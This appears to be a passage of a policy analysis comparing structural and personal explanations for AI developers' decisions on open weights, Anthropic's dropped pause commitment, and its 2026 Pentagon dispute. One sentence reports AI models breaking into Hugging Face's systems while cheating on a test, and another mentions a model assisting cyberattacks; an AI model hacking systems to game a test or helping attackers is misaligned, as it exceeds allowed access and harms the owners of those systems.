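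A structuralist can reply that without these disputes, other companies would have reached the frontier instead. Researchers could change jobs, cloud companies rented out chips, and by January 2018 Brockman already reported a "very large appetite" among investors. China also has several strong developers that did not originate in a quarrel at OpenAI. On this view, personal disputes only affect which companies stay at the frontier, and the number that can do so depends on money and chips.

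The reply is more convincing for 2023 than for 2015. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and demand for it gave investors an ordinary commercial reason to fund rivals. No comparable product existed in 2015, and OpenAI's first backers gave money without expecting a return. Without OpenAI, someone would probably have built a similar chatbot eventually, but the race might have started later and with Google further ahead.

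The new companies had few ways to pay for frontier training, whatever their founders intended. OpenAI stopped relying on donations after just over three years, and Anthropic never tried to rely on them. Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, but he had set up xAI as a for-profit company.

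## Which developers publish their model weights

Every developer that finishes a model has to decide whether to publish its weights. Several developers have made this decision more than once and from different positions, so it tests the structural account better than one-off events such as a founding, a quarrel between founders or a dismissal.

If structural incentives drive the decision, developers should publish their weights when they are behind or short of compute, because doing so wins users and lowers what the leaders can charge. They should stop publishing as they approach the lead.

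### What a developer gains by giving a model away

The prediction depends on five steps.

1. A developer that is behind sells little access to its models, so it gives up little revenue by letting people download them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.
2. Answering users takes chips. Once the weights are public, cloud companies and users run the model on their own chips, so a developer with few chips can still reach many people.
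3. Any cloud company can offer the model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The leaders then find it harder to charge a high price for a slightly better model.
4. Programmers build tools around the model, which makes them more likely to use the developer's next one.
5. As the developer's models approach the best available, customers will pay more for access that nobody else can sell, so publishing costs more. Rivals also learn more from the weights.

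When Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, published its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, it charged $0.60 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $2.50 per million of output. OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for comparable models, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told TechTarget that the low prices and open licence could attract developers worldwide.

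However, a developer can be close to the lead and still short of chips. The second step then favours publishing while the fifth favours secrecy, so the analyst can make a definite prediction only by deciding beforehand which matters more. There have been several such cases among developers.

| Model | Date | Developer's standing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Four months behind OpenAI's o1 | Published |
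| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Behind the leaders | Published, except the largest model |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | Among the leaders | Published, but GPT-5 stayed closed |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Third on one public leaderboard | Closed |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | Just behind the leaders | Closed |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Close to the leaders | Published |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | At the frontier since September | Published, but the newest model stayed closed |
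| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Close to the leaders in coding | Published |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Close to the leaders in coding | Closed |

### Meta changes course twice

Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 until April 2025. In July 2024, NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* gave a structural reason: unlike Microsoft and Google, Meta had no large cloud business through which to sell AI to other companies. If those companies built on Llama instead, Meta would gain influence over them, much as Google influences the phone industry through Android.

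Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also compared closed models to the iPhone, where Apple's rules and fees had constrained Meta for years. When Llama 4 came out, he said Meta's goal was to "build the world's leading AI, open source it, and make it universally accessible" (NDTV, *Meta Launches Llama 4*, 2025). Taken literally, this means Meta would keep publishing its best model after catching up with its competitors.

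Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but after Llama 4 disappointed, its new laboratory kept its first model, Muse Spark, closed. By then Meta was just behind the leading developers and had a model it might be able to sell. Mark Zuckerberg was still in charge and had not renounced his view of openness, so structural incentives explain the change better than his beliefs do.

Meta changed course again in August 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, Zuckerberg promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's best model, and repeated his argument about the concentration of power. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that Meta released an open-weight Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters on 15 October.

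Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, although the simple prediction was that it would publish less after reaching the frontier in September. It had announced a newer closed model only days before the release, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. Customers who wanted Meta's best model still had to get it from Meta, while the older, open model could take users from Chinese developers.

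A structuralist can therefore amend the prediction to say that developers near the lead keep their best model closed and publish a weaker one. This is plausible, but the amendment was made after the event. Zuckerberg's beliefs don't explain the timing any better, because he gave much the same reasons in 2024 and 2026, and Meta closed its models in between.

### OpenAI publishes from the front

OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 also fits the amended prediction. It had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019, but at the end of March 2025 it announced that it would publish the weights of a new one within months. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* noted that Llama, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral were gaining users at the time. OpenAI said it wanted advice from developers and researchers on making the model useful.

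In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of its open-weight model, which Altman said needed more safety tests. It published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in early August and released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. OpenAI was not short of compute compared with its rivals.

Giving away the smaller models cost OpenAI little, since its paying customers mostly wanted better ones. The release also gave companies that insist on running AI on their own machines an alternative to Llama and DeepSeek. We can infer almost nothing from the delay about how much safety mattered to Altman, because it lasted less than a month and OpenAI had little revenue at stake.

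### China's shortage of chips

US export controls bar Chinese developers from buying the most advanced AI chips, a constraint that Meta and OpenAI do not face. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

In November 2026, Epoch AI showed the size of the gap by comparing Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of the cooling equipment and other evidence that the site holds about 81,000 H100e.

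The difference comes from chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. A Chinese site with as much power as an American one would therefore have 40% of its computing capacity. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, and Epoch expects its output in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

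A single pair of sites can show how large a data centre Huawei has filled with its own chips. If one developer had all of Horinger, it would have about 13% of the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest user among the five American developers, had in December 2025. The comparison does not show how much compute any Chinese developer has, because developers can use several sites, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about eight times Horinger's capacity and roughly a third of the country's total.

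Spending by individual companies is better evidence for the prediction. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies that spend so much less on compute have good reason to publish their weights and let others supply the chips for their users.

### Moonshot and Alibaba choose differently

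The shortage alone does not determine whether a Chinese developer publishes its weights. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, said that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from openness and keeping their best models proprietary. Two months later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular tests. Moonshot then published the model's weights, according to The Decoder (2026).

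Kimi K3 was close to the lead in ordinary work such as coding, but British and American government evaluators found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at hacking, as The Decoder reported. A structuralist could say that Moonshot was therefore still behind and had reason to publish the model's weights, but that argument is weaker because customers choose a model mostly for ordinary work.

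Alibaba and Moonshot work under the same export controls but made different decisions about publishing weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised to publish only smaller models in the series. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reproduces Alibaba's measurements on the DeepSWE coding test, in which Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5.

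The companies' businesses might explain this difference, which distance from the frontier cannot. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max through its large cloud division, whereas Moonshot is a start-up that has to win customers without one. NZ Herald gave a similar explanation for Llama, saying that Meta published the weights partly because it had no cloud business. But having a cloud business doesn't always favour keeping weights private. Microsoft sells closed models and also earns money when customers rent its chips to run open ones.

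Alibaba published the weights of some earlier models and kept others closed, with no simple move from open to closed. Its smaller Qwen models made up the world's most downloaded open-weight family, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. But The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported that its flagship was already closed in September 2025. It is less clear whether Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship before Qwen4-Max, was open. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) counted it among the leading open-weight models. If that is right, Alibaba opened its best model for a few months and then closed the next one, although its chip shortage had not ended.

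### Why DeepSeek's founder says he publishes

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his reasons for publishing model weights in a July 2024 interview, six months before R1 made the company famous. He said that keeping a model closed would not stop competitors from catching up, so DeepSeek lost little by publishing. He also said that "Open-source is cultural, not just commercial", that giving back was an honour, and that openness attracted talented staff, according to Fortune (2025).

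Liang had little reason to impress investors at the time. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* noted that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek and that the company had no plans to raise money elsewhere. His statement is therefore more credible than one from a chief executive preparing to sell shares. But most of his reasons would appeal to any developer in DeepSeek's position. Only the honour of giving back is clearly a personal motive, and he mentioned it together with its benefit for recruitment.

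Liang's policy faced more pressure in 2026, when DeepSeek sought outside money for the first time. It raised 50 billion yuan from investors including the internet company Tencent and a state AI fund. According to Fortune (2026), Liang pledged in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open models, and senior managers told investors that research would come before short-term sales.

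Liang supplied 40% of DeepSeek's money himself, according to The Low Down (2026), so he depended on other investors much less than most founders do. Investors who wanted quick returns might have demanded that DeepSeek close its models. Liang's wealth gave him the freedom to follow his own views, much as Musk's donations once did for OpenAI. His aims would then explain why DeepSeek used that freedom to keep publishing its weights.

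DeepSeek's plans in Inner Mongolia may provide a stronger test. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to answer users' queries, and has no current plan to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch's figures for Horinger's next building imply that each chip provides roughly half an H100e, which would give DeepSeek about 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek could then serve many more customers itself, so it would lose more by letting other companies host its best model. If it publishes that model anyway, Liang's stated aims will have predicted its behaviour better than its need for other companies' chips did.

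### What Moonshot removed before publishing

Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

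The company said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This reason applies particularly to open models, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor how they use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Adding an ability that the model never learned is harder than removing safeguards.

Moonshot gave up some capability by filtering its training data, so this may be restraint against its own interest. The loss was modest, though, as the model kept its general coding skills and was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot also had other reasons to filter the data. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering software flaws. Moonshot must have done the filtering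 before the draft controls appeared, but it could have known what officials wanted.

Moonshot's American customers gave it another reason to make its models safer. The delivery company DoorDash and the coding company Cursor already used its products. In July the British and American evaluators had found that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objection, and officials in Washington were considering a ban on Chinese open models. A safer model would be easier for Moonshot to defend in the American market.

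Alibaba also filtered out material on cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, even though it kept Qwen4-Max closed. That makes the danger of open weights less likely to fully explain Moonshot's filtering. Both companies may have responded to the same regulators and customers, or Alibaba may have copied Moonshot. Evidence that Moonshot began filtering before the American threat of a ban would make its stated reason much more convincing.

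### Who signed the July letter

The possible ban also led American companies to take public positions. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter arguing that open models widen access to AI, increase competition and help defenders find software flaws. The letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

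Commercial interest gives a clear prediction about who would sign. Chip makers benefit when more companies run their own models, and software companies benefit when models are cheaper. Replit, which builds products on other developers' models, signed, and its president welcomed the "price pressure" Chinese models could apply (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Companies that mainly sell closed models would be expected not to sign, since a ban would have removed some of their cheapest competitors.

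The prediction was right for about a day. State of AI pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the letter's first list of signatories, but Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including SpaceX, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

Signing didn't oblige a company to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google gave up almost nothing by supporting open weights and could keep their best models closed. Google also rents chips to customers who run other developers' models on them. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared that the government would dictate which models companies could offer. But Anthropic had at least as much reason to fear this, because the Trump administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.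 The two companies both sold closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, yet only OpenAI signed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, which would protect American developers from competition without stopping criminals or foreign armies from using the models. He proposed three other measures:

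- tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims about safety. He argued that access to powerful models could help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus quickly but a defence could take years. The letter's supporters could point to a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI models had broken into the company's systems while trying to cheat on a test, and Hugging Face used open models to analyse the attack because commercial closed models refused to do it.

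All three of Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic's business. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, limits on distillation protect the models it sells, and a rich company can afford safety tests more easily than a small one. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, called the position defensible in principle but noted that it also suited a well-capitalised developer.

A company that cared only about revenue might have supported the ban, or at least kept quiet. Amodei opposed it publicly, although most of the industry had already done so and his opposition probably made little difference. His doubts about the letter's safety claims also predate the letter. Anthropic had warned in a May paper that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Anthropic's beliefs and its commercial interests therefore both predicted that it would not sign.

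OpenAI also sells closed models but signed the open-weights letter, so selling closed models doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic didn't sign. This doesn't prove that Amodei's beliefs made the difference, because OpenAI had released open-weight models in 2025 and had more to gain from appearing to support openness. Amazon's signing did not lead Anthropic to sign either, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor.

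## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, before the promise had ever required a pause, and gave its competitors' likely conduct as the main reason.

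### What Anthropic promised

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic described dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards it would need before a model had those capabilities. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central sentence of Anthropic's promise, which committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards were not ready.

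Anthropic could always revise the policy, which also contained an exception that let it loosen its rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces this exception through the early versions. In 2023 Anthropic could use it only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024 Anthropic could use it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

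The promise did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, although it had no proof that the model was dangerous. These safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

### What version 3.0 changed

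Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards as its own commitment. It had also planned to require itself to have security good enough to stop most state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights, but it made this a recommendation for the industry instead. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

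Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a commitment to publish two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, on which the company publicly grades itself. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve a Risk Report if it justifies going ahead mainly by the danger that other developers' models already pose.

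In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also changed its starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic would still delay

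Appendix A of the new policy sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct determines what Anthropic must do. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
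| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, but only two of the rivals can show that theirs are safe. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay in that case. It also doesn't require a delay when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

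The rule for a clear leader requires little beyond what the company's position would already predict, since in Armstrong and colleagues' race model a company with a comfortable lead can be cautious with little risk of losing it. The rule for a race among careful companies requires more. In the same model, a company level with its rivals could gain by being slightly less careful than they are, and Anthropic has promised not to do this. However, the promise no longer applies if even one rival is careless.

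Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 but did not change the three situations. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other cases. This addition does not oblige the company to do anything, and Anthropic (2026) described it as a clarification. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover.

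The definition of a highly capable model changed more. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also count the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

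AI could therefore be doing most of the research without triggering the rule. Anthropic does not count the threshold as met if AI's help only keeps progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed sharply without it.

### Similar clauses at Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's competitors had already made some of their safety rules conditional on what other developers did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone uses them.

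In April 2025, OpenAI added a narrower clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

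Anthropic's October 2024 clause came before both and resembled OpenAI's, since it let Anthropic relax its requirements only after a rival had moved towards a dangerous threshold. Version 3.0 has no such condition. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. However, Anthropic is more explicit about when it would delay.

Google funds its AI work from a large, profitable business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors. All three made exceptions for competitors' conduct, which suggests a pressure that does not depend on who runs the company or how it raises money. Imitation could also explain the shared exceptions, because many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* concluded that none of the three had a robust commitment not to release models it judged highly dangerous.

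### The case for a structural explanation

Anthropic's founders have said that they left OpenAI partly over safety, and the promise to pause was the best-known product of that concern. Anthropic later dropped the promise. An analyst who looked at the company's close rivals and fast-growing revenue would have expected it to do so or to find a way around the promise, while one who relied on the founders' stated aims would have expected the company to keep it.

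The company's leaders also gave a structural reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Semafor noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

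The timing also fits an explanation based on incentives, because the promise had been easy to keep while the thresholds were distant and was about to become difficult. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the report.

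Anthropic argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It did not claim that competition made a pause impossible. Its argument is about total risk, like the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe make in general terms. A company that cared only about safety could sincerely make the same argument, so the stated reason alone is not enough to show that commercial pressure overcame the founders' aims.

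### Did Anthropic change its mind about lone pauses?

Anthropic's aims may have stayed the same while its beliefs about the effect of a pause changed. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped in 2023 that tests would show clearly when models became dangerous, and that it would use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It had expected to be working with governments, rather than alone, by the time the strictest safeguards were necessary.

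Neither hope worked out as Anthropic had wished. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly and given priority to competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has described the highest security level it defines for model weights as "currently not possible".

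Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the change by saying that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026 and was looking for the firm commitments that would now do the most good.

This explanation combines the two accounts. The aims belong to Anthropic's leaders, but the beliefs that changed are mostly about governments and rivals, which a structural analyst would also have examined. One way to test the explanation is to look at how hard Anthropic worked for a common rule, since a company that believes only collective action can work should put great effort into achieving it. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying for stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument implied, though they accepted that the political climate was difficult.

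Even strong lobbying for a slowdown would not rule out self-interest. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, a company can also gain from a rule that slows its competitors along with itself.

### Was the promise ever credible?

A promise to pause is credible if, when the time comes, keeping it will be worth more to the company than breaking it. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the quarter in which it withdrew its promise. A pause costs more as revenue grows, so the promise was becoming less credible unless the value of a reputation for keeping promises grew as fast.

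Some observers had never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, pointed out that he had always called the policy empty. Williams and Freund had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the withdrawal brought Anthropic's policy into line with what the company would have done anyway, so it is poor evidence that competition overcame a sincere intention to pause.

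Anthropic's staff had described the promise very differently. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

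Habryka argues that Anthropic benefited greatly from the impression its staff gave, because it made people who worried about AI more willing to accept the company's work. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, since many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. He acknowledges that the company may never have strictly promised not to.

The ASL-3 safeguards are evidence against the most cynical reading. Anthropic built them because of the policy and introduced them before it had proof of danger. The company evidently kept its rules when the burden was manageable, but it is unclear whether it would have kept them if they had required a long pause.

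### Other options in February 2026

Anthropic had more than one viable option when it withdrew its promise to pause. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reported that the withdrawal came as the company secured $30 billion in new funding. The promise had been public for more than two years without keeping investors away, although some of them may have shared Yudkowsky's opinion of it. The selection argument that cautious companies lose their funding therefore does not show that Anthropic had to act that month.

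Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when it applied, kept it and invoked the exception for competitors' conduct, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little danger even if they added a lot.

Anthropic had alternatives to withdrawing its promise. It admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals carried on, had not yet arisen, so it could have waited. It could also have promised a pause of fixed length. Williams and Freund suggest that, with fairly little burden, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models.

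Anthropic's argument against waiting was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into very costly safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty makes it easier to report the danger honestly. This is a reason to choose the new policy, but it did not arise from a lack of money or the threat of collapse.

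### Breaking a promise for good reasons

Holden Karnofsky offers the broadest defence. He led the work on version 3.0 and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that companies know too little about the future to avoid sometimes binding themselves to the wrong thing. Karnofsky does not rule out a lone pause, and he has privately written down when he would favour one. The researcher known as davidad went further and argued that racing in 2026 gave most people now alive the best chance of a good outcome.

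Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. He also says a company can't experiment with firm commitments, because a commitment it is free to experiment with isn't firm. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. He mainly worries that the company can now justify almost any release by pointing to someone worse.

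Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have sacrificed a great deal by pausing. A Risk Report in which Anthropic identifies an unacceptable danger and then justifies going ahead will not alarm people in the same way. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable in return. Still, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they did at first, mainly because it is more honest and reveals more about models that Anthropic uses only internally.

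### What a later delay would show

The explanations lead to different expectations about when Anthropic would hold back a model after February 2026.

| Explanation | When Anthropic would delay |
|---|---|
| Competition decides | When it has a clear lead, or when rivals or the law slow everyone down |
| Its beliefs about lone pauses changed | When its leaders think that a delay would reduce the danger even if nobody joined in |
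| The promise was never credible | When the delay costs little, or brings in customers, staff or goodwill |
| It had other options and chose | When its leaders judge the delay worthwhile, even at real cost and with rivals close behind |

On 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

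On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said that the delay was not caused by a safety incident. Appendix A probably did not require the delay, because Anthropic did not have a clear lead and Amodei said that AI could not yet build its own successors without human help.

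The simplest structural prediction failed, because Anthropic slowed down with rivals close behind and no common rule. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Amodei called the delays "costly", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Both facts suggest that its leaders had a choice. But a sceptic could answer that Anthropic could delay without losing much, because six weeks is short and it had taken first place on Artificial Analysis' index earlier that month. It is debatable whether six weeks counts as the extended and costly pause that Mowshowitz described.

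Amodei's explanation is most consistent with a change of belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted to slow down enough to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe this was impossible. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had not explained how the company would recognise that point.

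Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for such models across the industry. As in version 3.0, the company commits to less on its own than it would ask of all developers together.

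## How rival developers answered the Pentagon's terms in 2026

A company's decision is easier to explain when its rivals have faced the same choice. In late 2025 and early 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses and lost its military business. OpenAI said it opposed the same two uses but signed an agreement with the department.

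### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin based the order's history of the dispute on facts that neither side contested.

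The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

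On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical. He objected to surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law would not rule this out.

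### Threats, penalties and lawsuits

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

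Anthropic did not agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and allowed up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here".

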